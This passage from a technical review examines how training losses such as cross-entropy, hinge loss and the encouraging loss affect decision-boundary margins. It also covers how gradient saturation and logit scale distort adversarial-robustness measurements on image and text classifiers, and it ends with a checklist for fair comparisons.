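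Pache and van Rossum ran no adversarial attacks, and the fragility they describe is to changes in the weights rather than the input. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by ten makes it less sensitive to a weight change of fixed size, but leaves every input as far from the boundary as before. Their results show that stopping at the first correct answer harms accuracy on new images, but they did not test whether it also makes those images easier to attack.

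### Training on after the last mistake

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* gives more direct evidence, because it measures robustness in a network with no training errors left. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a constant multiplies its logits by a fixed power of that constant. The paper proves that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends to increase the normalized margin of such networks once they classify every training example correctly. The normalized margin is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by a measure of the size of the weights, so scaling up the weights does not increase it.

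In practice the increase is very slow, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. To speed it up, the experiments set the learning rate in inverse proportion to the current training loss. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* gives these figures for one MNIST network, whose training accuracy was 100% throughout:

| Passes through the data | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
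|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00006 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00010 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

The researchers tested each of the five versions with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the prediction. Robust accuracy rose from the first version to the fourth on both training and test images. On the test images, the gain appeared only for perturbations larger than about 0.2, and the five curves were almost indistinguishable below that. Changing the attack's settings did not change this pattern.

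This is good evidence that training on correct examples can make a network harder to fool, since only correct examples were left to train on. However, between the fourth version and the fifth, the normalized margin grew about two and a half times, while robustness improved only slightly, and at some perturbation sizes not at all. The paper suggests that the network's sensitivity to its input was also changing. The training also used a highly unusual learning-rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, the normalized margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data, a level the special schedule exceeded well before its 935th pass.

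In more ordinary training, the boundary can instead move closer to the examples. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) trained networks with cross-entropy and estimated how far 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images lay from the boundary after each pass through the training data. They used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to where the boundary would then be. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the average distance jumped after the first pass, then fell over the rest of the forty passes as test error also fell. On MNIST, where errors were soon close to zero, the distance still shrank slightly.

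Mickisch and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy pushes the boundary towards misclassified images to classify them correctly. An image that has just become correct is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correct images. They add that this can't explain the whole decline, because correctly classified images in general were getting closer to the boundary.

That counts against the view that cross-entropy's continuing penalty is enough to protect correct examples. It doesn't contradict the longer experiment, where measurements began only after the network had stopped making training errors and the loss had fallen to 10⁻¹⁰. Perhaps the boundary moves closer to the data while the network is fixing its mistakes, and moves away only if training continues for an unusually long time. Neither experiment included a loss whose penalty falls to zero, so a network trained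 with hinge loss might have behaved the same way or worse.

### The encouraging loss

One response is that cross-entropy itself does too little for correct examples. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2022) argue this in *Well-Classified Examples Are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*. They say that its fading gradient holds back the learning of useful features and the growth of margins. It also limits how far training can lower the "energy" of the right answer, a score that should be low for the true class and high for the others. Their remedy, the encouraging loss, adds a bonus that grows as a correct prediction becomes more certain:

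$$L_{EL} = -\log p_y + \log(1 - p_y)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is close to zero when the true class has a low probability and falls without limit as that probability approaches one.

The effect is clearest in the gradient. A small increase in the true logit raises $p_y$ at the rate $p_y(1-p_y)$, so the two terms contribute

$$\frac{\partial L_{EL}}{\partial z_y} = (p_y - 1) - p_y = -1$$

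Cross-entropy's part of the gradient, $p_y - 1$, approaches zero as the network becomes confident, and the bonus exactly offsets this decrease in magnitude. In the four-logit example, multiplying the logits [1, −1, −1, −1] by five takes cross-entropy's gradient from −0.29 to −0.00014, while the encouraging loss's gradient stays at −1.

For every logit, including those of the wrong classes, the gradient of the encouraging loss is cross-entropy's gradient divided by $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. An example with $p_y = 0.99$ therefore has 100 times the influence it has under cross-entropy. Focal loss instead reduces the influence of such examples.

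Zhao and colleagues also describe more conservative bonuses. These follow the curve $\log(1-p_y)$ up to a chosen probability and then continue along a straight line, the tangent at that point. If the curve ends at 0.75, the gradient is −1 up to there and fades afterwards. If it ends at zero, the bonus is simply $-p_y$. The gradients with respect to the true logit are then:

| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Bonus $-p_y$ | Curve ends at 0.75 | Full encouraging loss |
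|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.19 | −0.46 | −1 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | −0.0001 | −0.0002 | −0.0005 | −1 |

Near certainty, the first conservative version gives a training signal about twice as strong as cross-entropy's, and the second gives one about five times as strong. Both signals fade in the same way as cross-entropy's, and only the full bonus maintains its signal.

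### What a constant push does to the boundary

The encouraging loss can also be written directly in terms of the logits:

$$L_{EL} = \log \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

This loss is a smoothed version of the largest wrong logit minus the true one. With two classes, it is exactly the negative of the output margin. Training then maximizes the sum of the output margins over all examples, so a very large margin on one example can make up for a small margin, or even a mistake, on another.

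The encouraging loss gives the close and distant examples in the opening case equal influence, whereas cross-entropy gave the close one 5,000 times as much as the distant one. Equal influence is a weakness if the aim is to protect examples near the boundary. A linear classifier trained with the encouraging loss on ten examples at +1 and one at −1 places the boundary at about −0.82, only 0.18 from the single example, because the ten have more combined influence. Cross-entropy would eventually bring the boundary close to the midpoint. Deep networks may not behave like this, and Zhao and colleagues report that their loss helps when some classes are rarer than others. But an argument that starts from the barely correct example does not naturally support a loss that gives that example no extra weight.

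The scaling objection is also stronger for the encouraging loss because, unlike cross-entropy, it has no lower limit. In the four-logit example, multiplying the logits by five lowers the loss from −0.90 to −8.90, and multiplying them by five again lowers it to about −49.

On CIFAR-10, output margins were centred near 15 for networks trained with cross-entropy and near 50 for those trained with the encouraging loss. With a conservative bonus, whose gradient fades, the centre was only about 17, as expected. Zhao and colleagues treat the larger margins as an advantage of their loss, but they didn't divide them by any measure of how sensitive the networks were to their inputs, so the images may be no further from the boundary than with cross-entropy. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) similarly criticises earlier methods that added margin terms to cross-entropy for enlarging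 margins only at the output layer.

### Whether the encouraging loss resists attacks

The attack results are better evidence than the margins because they at least involve changes to the input. On MNIST, networks trained with the encouraging loss kept higher accuracy than cross-entropy networks under both FGSM and PGD. Zhao and colleagues also ran AutoAttack. With perturbations of size 0.1, accuracy was 74.89% for cross-entropy and 79.31% for the encouraging loss.

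The FGSM and PGD results are the weaker evidence, because very large logits can saturate the softmax and leave such attacks with no gradient to follow. PGD clearly failed in another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which combined the encouraging loss with adversarial training. Accuracy stayed at 76.22% as the L2 limit on the perturbation rose from 3 to 100. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if their values run from 0 to 1, no two images are more than 28 apart in L2 distance. An attacker with a limit of 100 could therefore replace any digit with any other, and an effective attack would have brought accuracy close to zero.

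A similar loss failed a more revealing check. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) studies negative label smoothing, which is cross-entropy with a target slightly above one for the true class (about 1.05 in its experiments) and slightly below zero for the others. The gradient with respect to the true logit is then $p_y - 1.05$, which is still −0.05 when $p_y = 1$, so this loss also never stops training on correct examples.

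The paper's experiments used networks that recognise celebrities' faces, with perturbations of up to 8/255. For one large network, negative smoothing cut PGD's success rate from 100% to 13.94% and FGSM's from 96.09% to 13.38%. The paper concludes that negative smoothing makes models more robust. But these attacks were untargeted, so they succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer. Targeted PGD, which has to produce one particular answer chosen at random, succeeded 98.52% of the time against the same network, with the same perturbation limit and number of steps.

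An attack that makes the network mistake a face for a chosen other person also counts as a successful untargeted attack, so the true vulnerability to untargeted attack must be at least about 98%. The 13.94% figure is lower because the untargeted attack missed adversarial examples that existed. Targeted PGD did better than untargeted PGD in five of the six combinations of network and dataset, often by a wide margin. A single-pixel black-box attack showed no benefit either. Its success rate on the same network rose from 7.63% to 10.43%, roughly in line with the network's lower accuracy on clean images.

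*Be Careful What You Smooth For* doesn't prove that the MNIST result has the same cause. AutoAttack's mix of attacks should catch most failures of this kind, so the 4.4-point gain is harder to dismiss than the gains under FGSM and PGD. It is still a small difference on an easy dataset, and it may not carry over to colour photographs.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their encouraging loss makes networks more confident and slightly worse calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error was 0.062 with the encouraging loss and 0.031 with cross-entropy. If the gain under AutoAttack is real, it counts against the claim that high confidence makes a classifier vulnerable, because the encouraging loss raises confidence more than cross-entropy does, yet its network was harder to fool. This evidence is indirect, though, because the calibration figures come from CIFAR-10 and the attack results from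 MNIST.

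## The case that loss functions mostly change how well attacks work

Both cases so far rely on robust accuracies, which depend on the attack as well as the network. Rescaling a network's logits doesn't move its decision boundary, so any resulting change in measured robustness must come from the attack. Different training losses produce very different logits, and on the third view this explains much of the reported difference in robustness between them.

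### Attacking with a loss that reaches zero

FGSM and PGD can fail if they try to increase the loss that trained the network, which is the obvious choice, and that loss is a hinge loss. In the four-logit example, the image has logits [1, −1, −1, −1], so a hinge loss with a margin of 0.5 is zero and stays zero if the image changes slightly. The gradient is therefore zero for every pixel, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluation counts it as robust. PGD can start from a random point near the image, but it gets stuck too unless the true class's lead is below 0.5 at that point. If most images are like this, the reported robust accuracy will be close to the accuracy on clean images.

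An error-only loss is even worse for guiding an attack. Its gradient is zero at every input the network classifies correctly, so it gives the attack no direction until the input is already misclassified.

The remedy is simple, because an attacker doesn't have to use the training loss. Removing the hinge loss's cut-off leaves the difference between the largest wrong logit and the true one:

$$L_{diff} = \max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y$$

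This loss is the output margin with its sign reversed, and it does not flatten out when the correct class has a large lead. Many papers call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, who used it in their attack. Some call it the hinge loss, which is confusing because this loss has no zero-loss region.

### Cross-entropy and saturated probabilities

Cross-entropy is the most common attack loss, whatever loss trained the network. Its gradient with respect to the input is

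$$\nabla_x L_{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_x z_j$$

The first term lowers the true logit and the second raises the wrong ones. Both are tiny when the network is confident. Their small size alone doesn't weaken an L-infinity attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, but limited numerical precision can round those entries to zero.

In single precision, the common 32-bit format, a number close to one has about seven correct digits. Once the true logit is more than about 17 above the others, the true-class probability rounds to exactly 1 and the computed loss is 0. The first term of the gradient, which lowers the true logit, then becomes zero. The second term, which raises the wrong logits, can remain nonzero because the format can store numbers near zero that are far smaller than its rounding error near one. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing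 the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) calculate that the whole gradient becomes zero in single precision at a gap of about 103. The corresponding gap is about 17 in half precision and about 744 in double precision.

In the four-logit example, the gap is 2. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to 20, so the true-class probability rounds to 1. Multiplying them by sixty raises it to 120, so a cross-entropy attack in single precision has no gradient.

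Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called neural level sets. At the original logit scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss gave a much lower and more accurate estimate of robustness. Yu and Xu found that the gap between this network's two largest logits was in the thousands. They measured a robust accuracy of 79.1% with a cross-entropy attack, close to the clean accuracy of 81.3%, but only 40.1% when they used the logit difference as the attack loss.

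Saturation also affects networks not designed as defences. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) trained image classifiers in the ordinary way, without weight decay or other regularization, and attacked them with perturbations of up to 4/255. Many of the images that were still classified correctly had a cross-entropy below 10⁻⁸. The researchers attacked those images again, aiming at the runner-up class. For one CIFAR-10 network, this cut accuracy under FGSM from 28.7% to 9.9%, and under PGD from 6.3% to 0.1%. For a larger network trained on TinyImageNet, accuracy under FGSM fell from 19.8% to 3.4%.

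On a small CIFAR-10 network, the second attack lowered accuracy under FGSM by 8.7 points without weight decay and by 4.5 points with it. So two networks trained with the same loss can differ in measured robustness partly because one has larger weights.

Aiming at a particular class works because the targeted loss is large exactly where the untargeted one vanishes. An attacker who wants class $t$ lowers $-\log p_t$, whose gradient is

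$$\nabla_x(-\log p_t) = -(1 - p_t)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j \;\approx\; \nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$$

The approximation holds when $p_y$ is close to one and $p_t$ is close to zero. On a saturated network, the targeted attack therefore follows the unscaled gradient of the difference between two logits. This may also explain why targeted PGD worked so much better than untargeted PGD against the face-recognition network trained with negative label smoothing.

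Defensive distillation, a defence from the mid-2010s, is a well-known precedent. It trains a network on another network's probabilities while dividing the logits by a high temperature. Removing the temperature afterwards leaves the network with very large logits, and attacks that relied on the softmax gradient mostly failed. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in 2017, and their analysis, as Lee and Chandrakasan note, had already identified zero loss as a cause of gradient masking.

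Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling of the logits could in principle mask the gradient of the logit difference too, so they designed the DLR loss, which divides the logit difference by another difference between logits. Across 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness, the average robust accuracy under their version of PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the logit difference and 48.5% with DLR. On individual networks, the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR as an attack loss and never more than 5 points better.

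### Very low confidence

Cross-entropy attacks can also fail on networks with very low confidence, which matters for losses that stop penalizing a prediction once the correct class has a small lead, such as HEM with a small margin.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) suggests that when the logits are close together, the loss changes too little from one attack step to the next. But small changes should not hinder an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. The gradient's direction is also a problem. Because the wrong classes all have similar probabilities, increasing the cross-entropy raises all of them about equally, although the attacker needs only one to overtake the true class.

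Suppose the true class's logit is 0.4, the closest rival's is 0.2 and eight others are 0. The rival gets only 13% of the weight that the gradient places on wrong classes. Multiplying all the logits by 25 raises its share to 95%, so the attack concentrates on the class most likely to overtake the true one.

Yu and Xu proposed an attack loss that does this automatically. At every step, it divides the logits by the current gap between the two largest, which makes the gap 1, and then applies cross-entropy. If the attack has lowered the true logit in the example to 0.22, the gap is 0.02, so the division multiplies the logits by 50. The rival's share of the weight is then above 99%, whereas under plain cross-entropy it would still be 13%.

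They attribute the benefit instead to smaller rounding errors, which they say distort the gradient even well below the point of saturation. In their account, a gap of about 1 keeps the distortion small. One of their own tests counts against this, because when they repeated the attack on one network in half, single and double precision, the measured robustness hardly changed, although rounding errors are far smaller in double precision. On images where plain cross-entropy failed and their loss succeeded, the output margin under plain cross-entropy fell almost to zero within a few steps and then stayed just above it. This fits the explanation about wasted effort better, since the margin would be expected to behave this way if the attack had settled on an output where many classes are close behind the true one but none is ahead.

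Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the fixed gap of 1 with one recomputed at each step to make the main part of the gradient as large as possible. By their formula, the best gap for two classes is about 1.28, close to the earlier value of 1. The old and new versions gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of each other on 15 CIFAR-10 networks attacked in the L-infinity norm.

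### How much the attack loss matters

Schwinn and colleagues compared attack losses on 19 published CIFAR-10 networks, all trained to resist attacks. Two had unusually high average confidence, about 95% compared with 67% for typical networks. Two others never had more than 51% confidence in any prediction. For all four, a standard cross-entropy attack overstated robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points compared with stronger attacks.

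The researchers then designed an attack loss called Jitter. It rescales the logits so that the largest has an absolute value of 10, applies softmax, and measures the Euclidean distance from the correct answer. Random noise added to the output makes the attack try more of the wrong classes. These are the robust accuracies of the four unusual networks, in percent, under the same version of PGD with four losses:

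| Training method | Confidence | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-space restriction | High, with very large logits | 19.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MMA training | High | 50.1 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Manifold regularization | Very low | 52.3 | 47.8 | 21.3 | 7.5 |
| Hypersphere embedding | Very low | 61.6 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 54.5 |

The most striking case is the network trained with manifold regularization. Rescaling its logits while keeping cross-entropy as the attack loss lowered its robust accuracy from 52.3% to 18.3%, and a longer run with Jitter lowered it to 1.0%. The network therefore had almost no robustness, though it had appeared to withstand the original cross-entropy attack on about half the images. The DLR loss ignores the scale of the logits, yet attacking with it still left robust accuracy at 21.3%, so ignoring scale is not enough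 to make an attack reliable.

Scale also explains little about MMA training, which aims to increase the distance to the decision boundary directly. Attacks using the logit difference or DLR did slightly worse against it than attacks using cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues found much the same for an MMA-trained network, which had a robust accuracy of 47.1% under their rescaled loss but only 39.8% under AutoAttack.

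On the other 15 networks, Jitter gave robust accuracies 0.1 to 4.2 points lower than cross-entropy did. Yu and Xu found a similar range with their own loss, which lowered robust accuracy by 0.9 to 4.7 points on 17 of 19 CIFAR-10 networks. The drops were larger on the other two, at 7.6 points for the hypersphere network and 39.1 for the level-set network.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity's CIFAR-100 network was similarly sensitive to the attack loss. They also tested an untargeted attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. On that network, it brought robust accuracy within 0.2 points of the result from targeted attacks, in about a sixth of the time. The reverse order left robust accuracy four points higher. The choice of loss mattered less for L2 perturbations, where a CIFAR-10 network had 84.5% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and 83.6% under targeted attacks.

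For a network with extreme logits, then, even a difference of 40 points under a cross-entropy attack may mean nothing.

### Changing confidence without changing predictions

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested the third view's central claim directly on text classifiers. In this setting, an adversarial example is a passage with a few words or characters altered. They fine-tuned three language models, DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT, on tasks that included judging film reviews, recognising emotions in tweets and sorting news articles by topic. They used four attacks: BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and DeepWordBug, which alters characters.

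The researchers divided the networks' logits by a temperature at test time. A temperature far below 1 makes a network overconfident, and one far above 1 makes it underconfident. On the film reviews, which have two classes, DeBERTa's average confidence was 97.1% originally, 99.98% in the overconfident version and 50.00007% in the underconfident one. All three versions made the same predictions and had a clean accuracy of 89.0%.

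Training can also cause overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed this in an adversarial training method called DDi and traced it to gradient normalization, which divides each gradient by its length before updating the weights. A batch that the network already classifies well then affects the weights as much as a batch full of mistakes, similar to what happens under the encouraging loss. Adding gradient normalization to ordinary training raised average confidence to 99.96%.

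An attacker can respond by choosing a new temperature, attacking the rescaled copy of the network, and using the resulting texts on the original. Because the temperature never changes the predicted class, a text that fools the copy also fools the original. The researchers chose the temperature in two ways. In "calibration", they fitted it so that the probabilities matched the labels of a validation set as closely as possible. In "search", they looked for the temperature at which DeepWordBug did the most damage on that set. The table gives DeBERTa's robust accuracy on the film reviews, in percent.

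| Network | Attacker's adjustment | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| Overconfident | None | 37.7 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Overconfident | Calibration | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| Overconfident | Search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 21.1 |
| Underconfident | None | 31.2 | 21.0 | 25.2 | 32.2 |
| Underconfident | Calibration | 31.5 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 31.5 |
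| Underconfident | Search | 31.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| Gradient normalization | None | 33.7 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Gradient normalization | Calibration | 32.4 | 18.8 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| DDi | None | 39.2 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| DDi | Calibration | 31.8 | 18.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Overconfidence roughly tripled the measured robustness under three of the four attacks, and resetting the temperature removed almost all of the gain. This was inevitable for the rescaled networks, since they make the same predictions as the ordinary one. The result for gradient normalization is more informative, because that network had different weights and could really have been more robust, but any real improvement was at most about a point.

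Calibration failed on the underconfident network, apparently because it did not calibrate anything. The average confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. The search worked.

The other two models behaved similarly. Under PWWS, overconfidence raised RoBERTa's robust accuracy from 21.2% to 58.7% and BERT's from 21.2% to 53.3%. Underconfidence had a much bigger effect on the news articles than on the film reviews. On the news articles, DeBERTa's robust accuracy under PWWS was 42.3% in the ordinary version, 70.8% in the underconfident one and 88.2% in the overconfident one.

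TextFooler and PWWS begin by ranking the words of a text by their influence on the network's output. The researchers found that the rankings for the ordinary and overconfident networks had an average correlation of less than 0.3, even though the networks make identical predictions. Nearly all of the overconfident networks' probabilities were at 100%, so the attacks could not identify which words mattered.

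Saturation can therefore defeat a gradient-free attack that uses only the network's probabilities. A black-box attack is a reliable test for this problem only if it uses the predicted label or logits at a sensible scale. Transfer attacks were also a poor test in this study. The DDi network's robust accuracy was 50.0% on PWWS texts generated against the ordinary network. That is lower than the 61.1% from attacking the DDi network directly, but more than twice the 23.1% after calibration.

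None of these networks was trained with a loss that stops penalizing correct examples, so the study doesn't measure how much of any reported gain from a hinge loss is false. But it shows that changing confidence alone, without moving the boundary, can produce gains larger than most of those in dispute.

### Gains that survive rescaling

The third view shows that a gain may be false, but it doesn't show that every gain is. Raina and colleagues themselves found a gain after calibrating the temperature before attacking. They had trained DeBERTa on the film reviews with the logits divided by 200, keeping gradient normalization. Robust accuracy rose from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. On the news articles, however, a training temperature of 20 lowered robust accuracy under PWWS from 43.0% to 37.6%.

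The researchers suggest that a high training temperature pushes the logits of different classes further apart, so an attacker has to close a larger gap. The scaling objection applies to this too. Another possible reason is that correct examples keep influencing training at a high temperature. With two classes, the factor $1/(1+e^{m/T})$ sets the influence of an example with lead $m$ at temperature $T$. For a lead of 5, the factor is 0.007 at a temperature of 1 and 0.49 at a temperature of 200, close to the 0.5 of an example on the boundary. If this is the cause, the result favours continuing to train on correct examples, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

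Rescaling can refute a robustness gain more easily than it can confirm one. If an attack on the rescaled network finds the adversarial examples that the original attack missed, the gain was false. If it doesn't, the scale of the logits was probably not the problem, but the attack may have failed for another reason, as DLR did on the network trained with manifold regularization. The same uncertainty applies to the encouraging loss's gain under AutoAttack.

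### Checks for a comparison of training losses

Before reading a difference in robust accuracy as a difference in the decision boundary, one should check the following:

- **Attack loss.** Every network faces the same attacks, which include the logit difference or DLR as well as cross-entropy. An attack that uses only the training loss doesn't count.
- **Temperature.** The attacker tries a wide range of temperatures, both above and below one, and keeps the most damaging.
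- **Targets.** Some attacks aim at the runner-up and at several other wrong classes.
- **Logits and gradients.** The researchers report the gap between the two largest logits and the share of inputs with a zero gradient.
- **Steps and restarts.** Adding more no longer lowers robust accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one network with excessive weight decay and another with none. After five steps of PGD their accuracies were 7.1% and 0.1%, but after 100 steps the first network's was also below 0.1%.
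- **Perturbation size.** Robust accuracy falls to about zero as the limit grows very large.
- **Black-box attacks.** A query attack that sees only predicted labels finds few adversarial examples that the white-box attacks missed.
- **Counting.** An input counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.

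## What stopping does to the distance between data and decision boundary

In a small enough model, one can compute the boundary distance exactly and watch what each loss does to it.

### One weight and two examples

Suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and one output, $f(x) = wx + b$, and predicts the positive class when the output is above zero and the negative class when it is below. The training data are a positive example at $x = 2$ and a negative example at $x = 0$. The boundary lies at $x = -b/w$, and the most robust place for it is $x = 1$, a distance of 1 from each example. The output margin is $f(x)$ for a positive example and $-f(x)$ for a negative one.

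Suppose training starts from $w = 1$ and $b = -0.1$. The boundary is at 0.1, and the output margins are 1.9 for the positive example and 0.1 for the negative one. Both predictions are correct, so an error-only loss is zero and $w$ and $b$ don't change. An attacker can flip the prediction on the negative example by shifting it slightly more than 0.1.

A hinge loss with a margin of 1 does better from here. The positive example already meets that margin, but the negative one falls short by 0.9. The negative example is at $x = 0$, where the output does not depend on $w$, so training lowers only $b$. Training stops at $b = -1$, where both output margins are 1 and the boundary is midway between the examples.

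If the starting weights are ten times larger, at $w = 10$ and $b = -1$, the boundary is still at 0.1, but the output margins are 19 and 1. The hinge loss is therefore zero from the start, and training leaves the boundary where it is. With the smaller starting weights, training on the hinge loss corrected this same boundary.

Weight decay fixes this. Adding a weak penalty on $w^2$ to the hinge loss shrinks $w$. The negative example's margin is $-b$, which doesn't depend on $w$. The hinge loss therefore doesn't increase until the positive example's margin, $2w - 1$, has fallen from 19 to 1. At that point $w = 1$, and the boundary has moved from 0.1 to 1.

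Small starting weights have a similar effect in this example. From $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, with small steps and no weight decay, the hinge loss also ends at $w = 1$ and $b = -1$. So the bad outcome occurs only if the weights start large and the boundary starts in a poor place.

Logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, moves the boundary towards the middle without either remedy, but slowly. At $w = 10$ and $b = -1$, the negative example pushes $b$ down with a gradient of 0.27, while the positive example pushes it up with a gradient of about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. As $b$ falls, the negative example's gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{b}$, and the two gradients come close to balancing only near $b = -10$. Getting there takes on the order of $e^{10}$ steps, or 22,000, at a learning rate of 1.

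| Steps of gradient descent | Position of the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 |
| 22,000 | 0.94 |
| 485 million | 0.97 |

The first thousand steps give most of the benefit. The last three hundredths would take longer than anyone trains.

### Linear classifiers in general

With many inputs, $w$ becomes a vector of weights, and the example's arithmetic becomes a formula. For an example $x$ with label $y$ of +1 or −1, the L2 distance to the boundary is exactly the output margin divided by the length of the weight vector:

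$$d(x) = \frac{y\,(w \cdot x + b)}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

For a linear classifier facing an L-infinity attacker, the distance from a data point to the decision boundary is the output margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights. A loss can increase this distance by raising the output margin faster than the weights grow, or by shrinking the weights while the output margin stays the same.

The perceptron loss, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) dates to the 1950s, is zero once every prediction is correct. Training can therefore stop at any boundary that separates the classes, including one that almost touches an example.

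The support vector machine, a classifier built on the hinge loss, adds the missing part. When a linear boundary can separate the data, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every example } i$$

A support vector machine requires every output margin to be at least 1, so the nearest example is $1/\lVert w \rVert_2$ from the boundary. The smallest weights therefore give the largest distance, and the result is called the maximum-margin boundary. Most correct examples have an output margin above 1 and don't affect this boundary. It is still the most robust linear boundary because the objective also keeps the weights small.

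### Where cross-entropy ends up

Cross-entropy can find the same boundary without a penalty on the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss makes a linear classifier's weights grow as

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\hat{w}$ is the solution of the support vector machine without an intercept $b$. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows at most as fast as $\log\log t$, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches the direction of $\hat{w}$. Only the direction affects the predictions.

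Under cross-entropy, an example with output margin $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, so do all the margins and the differences between them. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, the one closer to the boundary has about 2.7 times the influence. After the weights have grown tenfold, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary count, and these determine the maximum-margin solution.

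The proof requires data that a linear classifier can separate, a small fixed learning rate, and a smooth, decreasing loss whose gradient has an exponential tail. The result holds from any starting point, and Soudry and colleagues extend it to cross-entropy with several classes, for almost all datasets. But the result depends on the training algorithm. In one of their experiments, Adam, a method that adapts the learning rate for each weight, reached zero training error but did not approach the maximum-margin boundary.

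Gradient descent favours the decision boundary with the largest L2 distance from the data, whereas coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, favours the one with the largest L-infinity distance. A classifier that is as robust as possible to L2 perturbations may therefore not be as robust as possible to L-infinity perturbations, and vice versa.

Focal loss also has an exponential tail, so the theorem should apply to it. If so, reducing the influence of correct examples does not change the boundary a linear classifier converges to, as long as that influence fades exponentially and never reaches zero. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin boundary. If the penalty fades too slowly, distant examples continue to affect the boundary's position. The encouraging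 loss is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions because it has no lower bound.

The theorem does not cover the hinge loss, because the hinge loss reaches zero at finite weights. Without weight decay, the final weights depend on the initial weights. In linear models, therefore, ending the penalty on correct predictions makes a classifier more vulnerable if the hinge loss is used alone, but not if it is used with weight decay.

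How much the theorem matters in practice depends on how quickly training approaches the maximum distance between the data and the decision boundary. Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, but the gap to that maximum shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps. Nacson and colleagues prove that increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient improves the rate to $\log t/\sqrt{t}$ for linear models with an exponential loss, but ordinary training does not do this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly growth in the weights, with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

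Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 400 and pass 4,000, training error fell from 0.07% to zero and validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. Validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 because the growing weights increased the network's confidence in its remaining mistakes. Critics of cross-entropy object to this overconfidence, but here it came with slightly better predictions. The experiment did not measure the distance between the data and the decision boundary.

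### When a penalty on the weights is a defence

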